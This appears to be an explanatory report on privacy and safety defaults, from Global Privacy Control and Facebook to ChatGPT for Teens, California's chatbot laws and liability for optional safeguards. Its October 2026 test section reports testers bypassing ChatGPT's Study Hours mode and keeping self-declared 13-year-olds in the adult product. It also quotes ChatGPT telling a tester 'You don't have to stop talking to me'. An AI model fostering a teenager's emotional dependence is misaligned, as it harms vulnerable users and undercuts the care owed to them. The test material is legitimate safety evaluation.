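Global Privacy Control, which dates from 2020, is technically very similar to Do Not Track. A browser sends each website a one-bit signal asking it not to sell or share the user's personal data. The main difference is that California requires businesses to obey the signal. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026) lists at least a dozen American states with such a rule. It also lists settlements with Sephora, Disney and other companies in cases involving the signal.

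Lawmakers still had to decide whether a signal that is on by default expresses a choice. In Colorado, the answer depends on how the person got the browser. Under *Default Settings for Universal Opt-Out Mechanisms* in the Code of Colorado Regulations, a default signal does not count if the browser came with the device. It does count if people installed the browser themselves and its maker advertised it as protecting privacy in this way, even if the browser never asked them about the signal. Under this rule, the default signal from Internet Explorer 10 on a new Windows 8 computer would not have counted. The rule is sensible, though some people presumably install a privacy browser because it is fast or a friend suggested it.

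California has no equivalent distinction. Under its regulations, a signal must be in a common format and come from a browser or tool whose maker has explained what the signal does. In comments to the state's privacy agency, the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association, asked for a ban on "default-on settings that presuppose consumer intent" (NAI, 2026). In 2025 the association released its own browser extension for sending the signal, so it accepts the signal and objects only to the default, much as the Digital Advertising Alliance did in 2012.

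From 1 January 2027, every browser maker covered by California law must include an easy-to-find setting for sending the opt-out signal. The law's text, in CalMatters' *AB 566* (2025), does not specify whether the setting should start on or off. Consumer Reports' *Key privacy legislation that would require universal opt-out signals in browsers* notes that Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in version when the legislature passed the bill. Legislators dropped an earlier clause that would have covered phone operating systems. If the large browser makers leave the setting off, research on defaults suggests that most people will never use it, much as few parents used the V-chip in their televisions.

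The agency, now known as CalPrivacy, opened formal rulemaking on 4 December 2026. CalPrivacy (2026) proposes to name Global Privacy Control in the rules and to require businesses to check for a signal before they start the kinds of tracking it covers. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), if a customer has sent the signal once and later logs in from a device that does not send it, the business may not treat its absence as consent. A business may still sell the data of an adult who has never sent a signal or otherwise opted out.

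*Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 websites that found Google ignoring the signal in 86% of cases. Outsiders can observe what passes between a browser and a company, but not everything the company later does with the data, so the figure may not equal the rate of legal violations. It does suggest that practice can stay close to what it was even after the law requires companies to honor the signal.

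### Facebook's move towards disclosure

In Facebook's early years, a profile was by default visible mainly to people at the same university. Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti examined more than 4,000 profiles at Carnegie Mellon University in 2005 and found that almost nobody had made theirs more private.

In December 2009 Facebook asked users to review their settings, and for many it preselected "Everyone" as the audience for their posts. It also made some information public for all users, including names and profile pictures. A month later its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the change by describing what the company would do if it were starting again: "we decided that these would be the social norms now".

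Users' earlier behavior does not support this account of the norms. In *Silent Listeners* (2013), Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti followed 5,076 Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon from 2005 to 2011. In the early years, these users showed less and less personal information to strangers. After Facebook changed its settings and layout in 2009 and 2010, public disclosure of several kinds of information rose again. Throughout the period, users also shared more and more with their friends, and therefore with Facebook and sometimes with app makers and advertisers.

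The sample came from one university, its members were growing older, and Facebook changed several things at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the defaults. Even so, many of these people eventually changed settings that hardly anyone had touched in 2005, so ignoring a setting for a year or two does not mean accepting it. Facebook then undid part of what they had done.

Facebook later moved partly back toward privacy, though names and profile pictures stayed public. A settlement that the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2011 required it to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. In May 2014 it changed the default audience for new users' first posts from the public to friends, saying that accidentally sharing with everyone was worse than accidentally sharing only with friends.

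### Article 25 and the TikTok fine

Since May 2018, Article 25(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. In particular, a service may not by default make personal data available to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned takes some action. Facebook's "Everyone" setting would have been hard to reconcile with this rule.

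The GDPR mandates that personal data be kept private by default, but users can still choose to make their data public. When an organisation relies on consent, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to advertising cookies in its 2019 Planet49 judgment.

In September 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly for breaches of Article 25 of the GDPR. In the second half of 2020, TikTok made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default, so anyone could see their posts, even without a TikTok account. A registration screen offered teenagers two buttons, "Go Private" and "Skip", and skipping left the account public. European regulators found that this design nudged children towards the public setting and was unfair.

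TikTok pointed out that it had switched under-16s to private accounts eight months before the investigation began, so the fine did not cause the change. The fine mainly affected other companies, which learned that a public default for children could cost them hundreds of millions of euros.

### Conversations with chatbots

Article 25 of the GDPR has not made AI developers ask permission before training on what people type. It limits them to the data they need for a given purpose, but they define the purpose, and almost any conversation can seem necessary for training a better model. Developers in Europe can also rely on "legitimate interests" instead of consent. They must then weigh their interests against the user's and let the user object, often through an opt-out switch.

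In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of six large American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to use consumers' conversations for training by default. ChatGPT's setting for turning this off is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which makes opting out sound a little selfish.

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic had been the exception, generally not training on consumers' chats unless they sent feedback or its safety systems flagged a conversation. That August it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats from people on its free and individual paid plans if they allowed it, and would keep that data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had to answer by a deadline to keep using the service, which nominally made this an active choice. But the screen showed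 a prominent "Accept" button above a smaller switch for training that was already on, so anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch had agreed to the training.

The advertisers' argument of 2012 also applies when the default favors data collection. If a setting that Microsoft preselected represented Microsoft's choice, then a switch that Anthropic preselected represents Anthropic's. Anthropic did show and explain the switch to every user, more directly than Windows 8 did. But the case for requiring a deliberate answer is stronger when agreement lets a company keep someone's conversations for years than when it only stops an advertiser from recording visits. If a user refuses by mistake, the developer loses some data and the user can easily correct the setting, but removing a conversation's influence from a trained model is very difficult.

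Users complained about Anthropic's change, and the company moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October but kept the policy. Other objections achieved more. OpenAI added its opt-out switch in April 2023, while Italy's data protection authority was blocking ChatGPT, but OpenAI left training on by default. In 2024 users of X discovered a preselected setting that let the company use their posts to train the chatbot Grok. Ireland's regulator went to court, and X agreed to stop using public posts it had collected from Europeans over about three months. In August 2023 customers of the video-calling company Zoom noticed terms that seemed to allow it to train AI on their calls, and Zoom ruled this out within a week.

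### Who could ignore the default, and who paid for it

A company that receives a privacy request usually loses money by obeying it. Nobody enforced Do Not Track, whereas Apple could withhold an identifier from companies and California can sue them. Enforcement seems to have mattered more than whether the user chose deliberately, since Do Not Track achieved little even when users turned it on themselves.

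The interests of whoever sets a default help explain which way it moves. According to PPC Land, Apple often takes a commission when people pay for apps but generally gets no share of publishers' advertising revenue, so it could afford to let users refuse tracking. Facebook and the AI developers wanted the data themselves, so they had good commercial reasons to move defaults towards disclosure where no law or powerful group of customers stopped them. Users who never opened the settings menu could not prevent the change.

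There is less evidence that privacy defaults have become social expectations among the general public. Android has no equivalent of Apple's prompt, and few people seem to blame Google for that. Tracking is hard to see, so a person whose phone lacks the protection may never notice. The expectation is stronger for children's accounts, at least in Europe, where a company that makes these accounts public by default now has to defend that choice to a regulator.

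Business customers have a protective default too. In March 2023, after criticism, OpenAI stopped training by default on data from companies using its programming interface, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to business accounts. These customers have lawyers who read the terms, and they can move their spending to another developer. A developer that began training on their documents without asking would quickly have to justify it to them, while people who use its free chatbot have to find the setting that turns training off.

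## Chatbot protections for teenagers: from opt-in controls to automatic enrolment

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers began as settings that families had to find and turn on. Eleven months later, OpenAI was automatically applying a set of them to every account it believed belonged to a minor. California then wrote similar defaults into law, and outside testers compared the product before and after the change. This makes it the best-documented case so far of an AI safety default becoming a social expectation.

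### From linked accounts to ChatGPT for Teens

In September 2025 OpenAI let parents link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and adjust the settings on the teenager's account. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls* quoted the company calling this a "good starting point" towards a system that would predict users' ages and apply teenage settings automatically. OpenAI therefore planned the default before it could have learned anything from how families used the opt-in version. The campaign group Fairplay (2025) criticised the plan, saying "Just labeling something a teen version does not make it safe for teens."

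Age prediction followed on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave. If it estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to material such as graphic violence, sexual role play, dangerous viral challenges and unhealthy dieting. Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up already had extra safeguards, so the new system mainly affected those who had not given it.

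OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It automatically enrols people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version is the same chatbot with different settings, instructions and reminders. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, explained in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers will use AI anyway, so the tools "need to be by default safe".

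The name covers protections that work in very different ways.

| Protection | If nobody acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| No romantic language, claims to have feelings, or encouragement of emotional dependence | On | Only OpenAI |
| "Reduce sensitive content" | On | Not the teenager; it appears among a linked parent's settings |
| Study Hours, when new chats open in a tutoring mode | Off | Teenager or linked parent; the teenager can also leave the mode in any chat |
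| Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off | Teenager or linked parent; a teenager cannot lift a parent's schedule |
| Alerts to a parent about a possible crisis | Off until the accounts are linked | The teenager, who can refuse the link or end it |
| Keeping chats out of model training | Off | Teenager or linked parent |

Families cannot change the rules about romance and feelings, but a parent may be able to change the default content filter. The alerts, the protection most likely to matter in an emergency, are still opt-in. If families link ChatGPT accounts as rarely as they used Instagram's supervision tools, the alerts will reach few parents. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, raised this concern at the launch. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, says that parental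 controls fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them.

### Age prediction with invented numbers

Automatic enrolment can only be as accurate as the age estimate behind it. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to minors, a system that caught 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would miss 10 minors and enrol 45 adults.

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
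|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not restricted | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A third of the restricted accounts (45 of 135) belong to adults, although the system classifies 95% of adults correctly. There are nine times as many adults as minors, so even a small error rate among adults restricts many of them. If minors owned only 50 of the 1,000 accounts, slightly more than half of the restricted users would be adults.

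OpenAI says that when it is not confident about someone's age it will "default to a safer experience". In the example, a more cautious system than the first might miss three of the 100 minors instead of ten, but restrict 135 adults (15%) instead of 45.

The result also changes when some teenagers give their real age. If 60 of the 100 minors do, the system has 40 left to find. At the original rates, it finds 36 of them and still flags 45 adults, so most of the people it moves by prediction alone are adults.

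OpenAI has not published the real error rates of its system for identifying minors. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* pointed out at the launch that nobody outside the company knew how many minors the system identifies or how many of them regain full access. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. This takes little effort, but research on defaults suggests that some adults will not do it, and others may never notice that ChatGPT's answers have changed.

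### What other companies did

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. The same month, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' chats with its AI characters. In January 2026, it decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version. According to The Next Web, Meta said in July 2026 that it would alert parents when teenagers discussed self-harm with its AI.

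Google instead widened children's access to its Gemini chatbot. In 2025 it began opening Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts, with access on unless the parent turned it off. Axios reported that in August 2026 Google switched Gemini on inside Google Classroom for American schools. Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults and disables accounts it finds belong to minors.

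By the autumn of 2026 these companies all treated minors as a separate category, but they handled them differently. Anthropic excluded them, Character.AI excluded them from its main feature, and OpenAI and Google offered them a restricted version. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, had a Kids Mode, but Common Sense Media found that it did not work and that Grok did not effectively identify teenagers. The common practice was not to knowingly give minors the adult product, but no single setting had become standard.

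### The test of October 2026

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts when OpenAI announced the new version, so the institute repeated the same prompts afterwards. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half between 13 July and 17 August and half between 25 August and 28 September. On 7 October it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it (Youth AI Safety Institute, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

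Some protections worked. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role play, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for extreme dieting. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of ChatGPT's advice sound.

The parental alerts did badly. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and posed as teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert. In the rest of the testing, which ran for weeks, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one of them three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two that came after the launch both arrived within an hour of testing on the topic.

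The institute inferred from this that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI gave the institute a simpler explanation, that alerts do not work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. It added this to its help pages only after the test. The institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for longer, but did not say how many. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked for weeks and were on paid plans, while the new accounts were free, so the test does not show which of these differences explains the alerts. It does show that parents are mistaken if they assume alerts work as soon as they link an account.

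To assess crisis referrals, three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for outside help. Testers then counted the referrals ChatGPT offered in reply.

| Share of the 201 answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
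| encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's most quoted finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the third row. But it had missed nearly as many before the launch, and the difference of about six answers could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss. The referral rate fell from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% on depression. On drugs and alcohol, it rose from 4% to 58%.

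OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that its test cannot separate such a change from the effect of the teenage settings. The test therefore shows that the hotline results were worse after the launch, but not that the launch made them worse.

Testers also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and spent seven days using them as younger teenagers would. They sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never moved the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI replied that it deliberately waits for several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that it gives users some added protection in the meantime (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). A one-week test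 cannot show that the system would have failed after two weeks. Writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) objected that seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version, which holds whether or not the system eventually works.

OpenAI told Fried that its own, much larger data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the period. That would answer the institute on referrals only if hotline information appeared in a larger share of relevant conversations. The launch may have placed more accounts in the under-18 category, which would raise the number of displays even if ChatGPT was no more likely to offer a hotline in a relevant conversation.

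Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute discloses its industry funding in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) and says it keeps full editorial control. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. The funding evidently didn't soften the verdict. A stronger reason for caution is that Common Sense Media also campaigns for laws on chatbots and children, so it has a position on how governments should regulate the products it tests.

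### Expecting protection and having it

Study Hours lets a parent set times when ChatGPT adds "@study" to a teenager's messages, which turns on the tutoring mode. Testers found that they could leave this mode by deleting the prefix once per chat, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. The institute counted this as a failure, but OpenAI told Fried that it had intended teenagers to be able to leave.

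The institute writes that "Study Hours is a default, not a lock," and OpenAI's help pages describe it as choosing how new chats start. Both descriptions are accurate. But a parent who schedules homework time probably imagines something closer to a lock, and the institute's main worry is that such parents will relax. The survey of Austrians and Germans about organ donation gives that worry some support, though no one has yet measured whether parents supervise less once they know that ChatGPT has a teenage version.

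People can therefore believe that a default is protecting teenagers before it takes effect. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August, and the institute found that they went live on 10 September. For three weeks, a parent who had read the announcement could have been relying on alerts that were not yet active.

By October, critics, journalists and OpenAI all took it for granted that a chatbot should treat teenagers differently from adults, and they were arguing about how well the protections worked. OpenAI said that its safeguards worked better than the test suggested. It did not claim that it was free to leave teenagers with the adult product. Experts interviewed in August for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* had likewise wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended the product.

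There is much less evidence about ordinary parents. Common Sense Media reported in March 2026 that children are more optimistic about AI than their parents are, but that both agree AI safety is important. The Next Web mentions a survey from July in which half of parents worried about reliance on AI. Neither finding shows what parents expect of chatbots, or whom they would blame if a protection were missing. A worried parent may want protections and assume that no chatbot has them, or assume that all of them do, or think that supervision is the family's job. British parents who left their broadband filters off mostly gave reasons of the last kind.

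### Why only teenagers?

Once a company says that a chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence in a 17-year-old, people can reasonably ask why it should do so in an 18-year-old. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who had no part in the October test, said of humanlike language and names, "It's not OK for kids, probably not for adults as well."

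OpenAI answers that it wants to "treat adults like adults", and age prediction allows it to do so. It had also planned a less restricted adult mode, since shelved, that relied on the same division between adults and minors. The argument is reasonable for violent fiction or frank questions about sex, which many adults want and can handle. It is weaker for suicidal users, who still need a hotline when they are adults.

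Lawmakers have mostly made the same distinction between protections for all users and extra protections for minors. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots, whatever the user's age, to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 also requires a crisis protocol for everyone, and adds duties only for minors.

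Adults may get the teenage protections for the more practical reason that a company does not know how old they are. The institute recommends that OpenAI treat all users as minors until it has verified that they are adults. If OpenAI agreed, hundreds of millions of adults would have the protections by default and would have to prove their age to turn them off. Australian adults face much the same requirement when they want to turn off a search filter.

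### How the default became a mandated default

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. Under the law, if a company knows that a user is a minor, its companion chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Hours later, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with them.

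Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a bill of this kind, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. In January 2026 the two organizations dropped their competing ballot measures and backed a joint one. Common Sense Media (2026) said the joint measure would require age checks, give parents control, and ban simulated romance and advertising aimed at children. Other child-safety groups objected to settling the matter by ballot, and the partners dropped the measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill that followed as building on the partners' framework.

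Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. From 1 July 2027 it will require companies that let minors use companion chatbots to start them on settings that only a parent can change. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), specifies these defaults:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with an exception for older teenagers
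- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots.

If no parent has linked an account, nobody may change the settings. If few families link accounts, the legal default could work as a fixed rule for most Californian teenagers.

A company can avoid these duties by excluding minors, as Anthropic does, but it must then explain publicly how it checks ages. A company that chooses not to determine ages must give every user the children's protections, and may relax the parental settings only for people it actually knows to be adults. Under the law, protections for teenagers could therefore become the default for adults too.

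Under the signed text of California's law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify a linked parent or give the teenager a direct way to reach a crisis line. This is looser than some reports suggest. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) states that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A June draft would have required a notice within 12 hours whenever a linked account showed a substantial risk of serious harm. Legislators also dropped a default under which companies would have deleted minors' conversations within 48 hours.

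California is ahead of the federal government on chatbot protections for teenagers. In October 2025, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, but at the end of August 2026 OpenAI still described California as acting "in the absence of federal action". In September 2025, Australia's regulator registered industry codes that, from March 2026, require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children.

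### Lawsuits, legislators and the default

At each stage, legal or political pressure came before the new protections. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company announced parental controls a week later. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and four others to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. Age prediction began less than three weeks after SB 243 took effect. California's Senate had passed a version of SB 1119 by 39–0 before ChatGPT for Teens existed, so that product cannot explain the vote. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, credits "years of relentless advocacy from lawmakers, families, and safety experts". The dates support this account, though Padilla has a political interest in promoting it.

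The content of California's law also suggests that it did not simply ratify what companies were already doing. Australia's search code closely matched Google's existing defaults, but California's time limits and restriction on memory did not match OpenAI's. ChatGPT left memory on for teenagers, and the institute saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts.

By then, the idea that protections should be on from the start was hardly in dispute, even among businesses that had often resisted such rules. In April 2026 an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked for changes to SB 1119, complaining that it overlapped with SB 243. But CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) welcomed the bill's "default protections, and parental controls".

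ChatGPT's defaults probably helped with this, though nobody can measure how much. OpenAI could use its new product as evidence that the law was workable. Thirteen days after the launch, O'Leary (2026) described OpenAI's protections for teenagers in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* as "part of the baseline experience, not optional settings that users can turn off", and said such protections should apply automatically to everyone identified as 13 to 17. A company that has already paid for a protection also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to be required to have one.

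OpenAI influenced the details as well. O'Leary praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature", and the final text appears to let companies with safeguards against its misuse leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman tried to lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that late amendments narrowed the circumstances in which families can sue, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive was involved.

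The default most clearly changed the standard that critics could apply. In 2025 campaigners had to argue that a chatbot should not talk like a teenager's friend. By October 2026 OpenAI had published a rule against it, and the institute could quote that rule alongside ChatGPT's reply of "You don't have to stop talking to me" to a tester whose friends said the tester talked to it too much.

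## Who is accountable for a default, and how common practice becomes a legal duty

The Youth AI Safety Institute could quote OpenAI's rule back to the company, but it could not make OpenAI pay anyone. People who call a company accountable for a default may mean that the default helped cause some harm, that the company owes an explanation for it, or that the company is liable, meaning a court can make it pay compensation or change the product. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968).

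Owing an explanation and being legally liable do not always go together. British broadband filters kept people from reaching a charity's service for rape survivors, and the providers owed the charity an explanation, but it probably had no legal claim against them. Conversely, European law can make a company liable for a fault that another firm introduced, if the company sold the product under its own name. When a default becomes expected practice, companies that lack it have to explain themselves, and if it becomes a legal duty, they also face liability.

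### "The user could have changed it"

A company can answer a complaint about a default by pointing out that the user was free to change it. Spelled out, the defence runs as follows:

1. The user knew that the setting existed.
2. The user was able to change it.
3. The user understood what might happen if it stayed as it was.
4. The user therefore chose the outcome, and the company is not responsible for it.

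Even when the premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because two parties can share responsibility. A company can predict roughly how many users will leave a protection off, even though it cannot know which ones.

The premises are also easier to establish for someone who switched a protection off, and so must at least have found the setting, than for someone who never switched it on and may never have heard of it.

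Technology companies have argued both sides of whether users have chosen the settings and terms they are given. In 2012 advertisers refused to honour Do Not Track when Microsoft had switched it on, arguing that a setting users hadn't touched was not their choice. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to throw out a privacy suit because the user had "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Accepting terms is at least an act, unlike leaving a setting unchanged. But few people read the terms, so acceptance is poor evidence that they understood what was at stake.

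The defence is weakest against a child. A 13-year-old may not know that a setting exists, probably cannot judge the risk, and in ChatGPT cannot change some of the settings without a linked parent. The argument then shifts to the parent, as it did when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The defendants argued that she could not claim they had failed to warn her, since her complaint did not show that she had used parental restrictions or routinely read warnings. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), rejected this argument because it knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings.

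According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell's therapist did not know he was using Character.AI and blamed social media for his problems. If so, even adults looking for a cause did not know which app's settings to check.

### When a seller may leave a safeguard to the buyer

The defence is stronger against business customers and experts. American courts have long dealt with it in cases about machinery. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective design, even if it took reasonable care. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals made an exception for some optional safeguards.

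Huntington Coach, which ran 190 school buses, bought ten new ones without an alarm that sounds when the bus reverses. Its president knew about the alarm but decided against it because "it screams" and he planned to park the buses in a residential neighbourhood where people were already complaining about noise. He told drivers to sound the horn instead. One of the buses later reversed into a driver, Concetta Scarangella, and severely injured her. She lost her lawsuit against the manufacturer, in which she argued that the alarm should have been standard.

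The court held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safeguard when three conditions hold:

- the buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and knows that the safeguard is available;
- in some normal uses, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without it;
- the buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it, given how the buyer plans to use the product.

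A company cannot rely on the buyer's knowledge if its product is dangerous in every normal use. The argument that "the user could have changed it" has no similar condition about normal uses.

Huntington's president easily met the test, but the bus hit someone else. Similarly, when a deployer turns off one of a developer's safety defaults, the deployer makes an informed decision but its users bear the risk.

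A later New York case is even closer to a deployer's position. Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader, a small construction vehicle, for two days. A small tree came through the open front of the cab and killed him. The rental company had paid about $22,000 for the machine and had not bought an optional door kit costing $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million and assigned half the fault to the rental company and half to the two Bobcat companies. The first appeal court upheld the verdict, ruling that the optional-safeguard exception could never apply to sales to rental firms.

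In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York* (2019), Chief Judge DiFiore disagreed. She wrote that a rental company may know its customers well and control who gets which machine, so it may be able to weigh the risks on their behalf. The court ordered a new trial against Bobcat without deciding whether the exception protected it. Judge Jenny Rivera dissented. She thought the renter was in the best position to weigh the risk, but that the evidence did not show he had the information to do so.

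Rivera's objection seems stronger for chatbots than for loaders. Rental staff can ask each customer how they plan to use the machine, and the staff in this case testified that they did. A chatbot's deployer may know almost nothing about the user, and the user cannot see which defaults the deployer has changed.

The exception is narrow in practice. In *Passante v. Agway* (2009), which concerned equipment at a loading dock, the Court of Appeals voted four to three to reinstate an injured man's claims because the exception's conditions were not met. Mausler, in *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses*, thought the decision might have changed the law on optional equipment. In 2021 a New York court found the defence open to dispute because an employer had testified that he "didn't know" he could have bought his truck with a reversing alarm. A developer relying on similar reasoning would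 need to show that the deployer knew about the particular setting, and a line in a long technical manual might not be enough.

Experts who are injured themselves have the weakest complaint. The Scarangella opinion cites an earlier case about a successful motorcycle racer who sued because his motorcycle had no side crash bars. He had removed such bars from a previous motorcycle, and he lost. The closest AI equivalent is a programmer who turns off an agent's requests for approval after years of using such tools. But even this programmer may not understand the risk as well as a racer does, because an agent's error rate can change with every new model, and often only the developer has measured it. A developer that has not published the rate cannot easily claim that the programmer accepted it.

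### Dividing responsibility for one failed default

Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework app on another developer's model. By default the model gives a crisis-line number when someone mentions suicide, but the developer lets deployers override this. The tutoring company instructs the model to discuss only schoolwork. When a 14-year-old writes about wanting to die, the app offers to return to algebra. The child's parents installed the app and never looked at its settings. The regulator has limited its crisis rules to companion chatbots.

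| Party | Part in the failure | Explanation it owes | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Let deployers remove the referral | Why it allowed this, and whether it tested such instructions | Possible, if the model or the guidance to deployers was inadequate |
| Deployer | Gave the instruction that suppressed the referral | Why it never checked what the app would do in a crisis | The most likely, since it designed and sold the app |
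| Parents | Did not check the settings | Little, as few people would expect this risk from a homework app | Unlikely, though in some American states a parent's negligence can reduce the parent's own damages |
| Regulator | Left homework apps out of its rules | Why it drew the line there | Very unlikely, since courts rarely award damages for policy choices |

The deployer is the most accountable, because it changed the default and could have discovered the problem with a single test message. The developer is next, because many deployers will write similar instructions and only the developer can see the pattern and make the referral a fixed rule. The developer would be more accountable if it had told deployers that no instruction could remove the referral, and less accountable if it had clearly warned them that one could.

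Naming "the developer" as accountable is also too vague if nobody inside the company owns the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a European code under which AI companies must assign four responsibilities for systemic risks: owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The same division would suit a default, although the code covers large-scale dangers rather than app settings. One manager would decide whether deployers may override the referral, and somebody else would check how often they do.

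### How common practice becomes evidence of care

American law can turn a practice into a duty without any new statute. Typically this happens as follows:

1. A few companies adopt a protection, which shows that it is possible and affordable.
2. Someone suffers harm from a product that lacks it and sues for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care.
3. The plaintiff offers the other companies' practice as evidence of what a careful company does.
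4. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any duty of care, and a jury usually decides whether it fell short.
5. After a verdict or an expensive settlement, lawyers and insurers tell other companies to add the protection, even if the outcome doesn't formally bind them.

The best-known answer to how much weight an industry's practice should carry comes from a case about tugboats. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but neither tug received them because the radios on board, which belonged to the masters personally, were not working. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

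In *The TJ Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable. He accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but said that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts ultimately decide what care is required, because some precautions are so important that a company is at fault for omitting them even if everyone else does.

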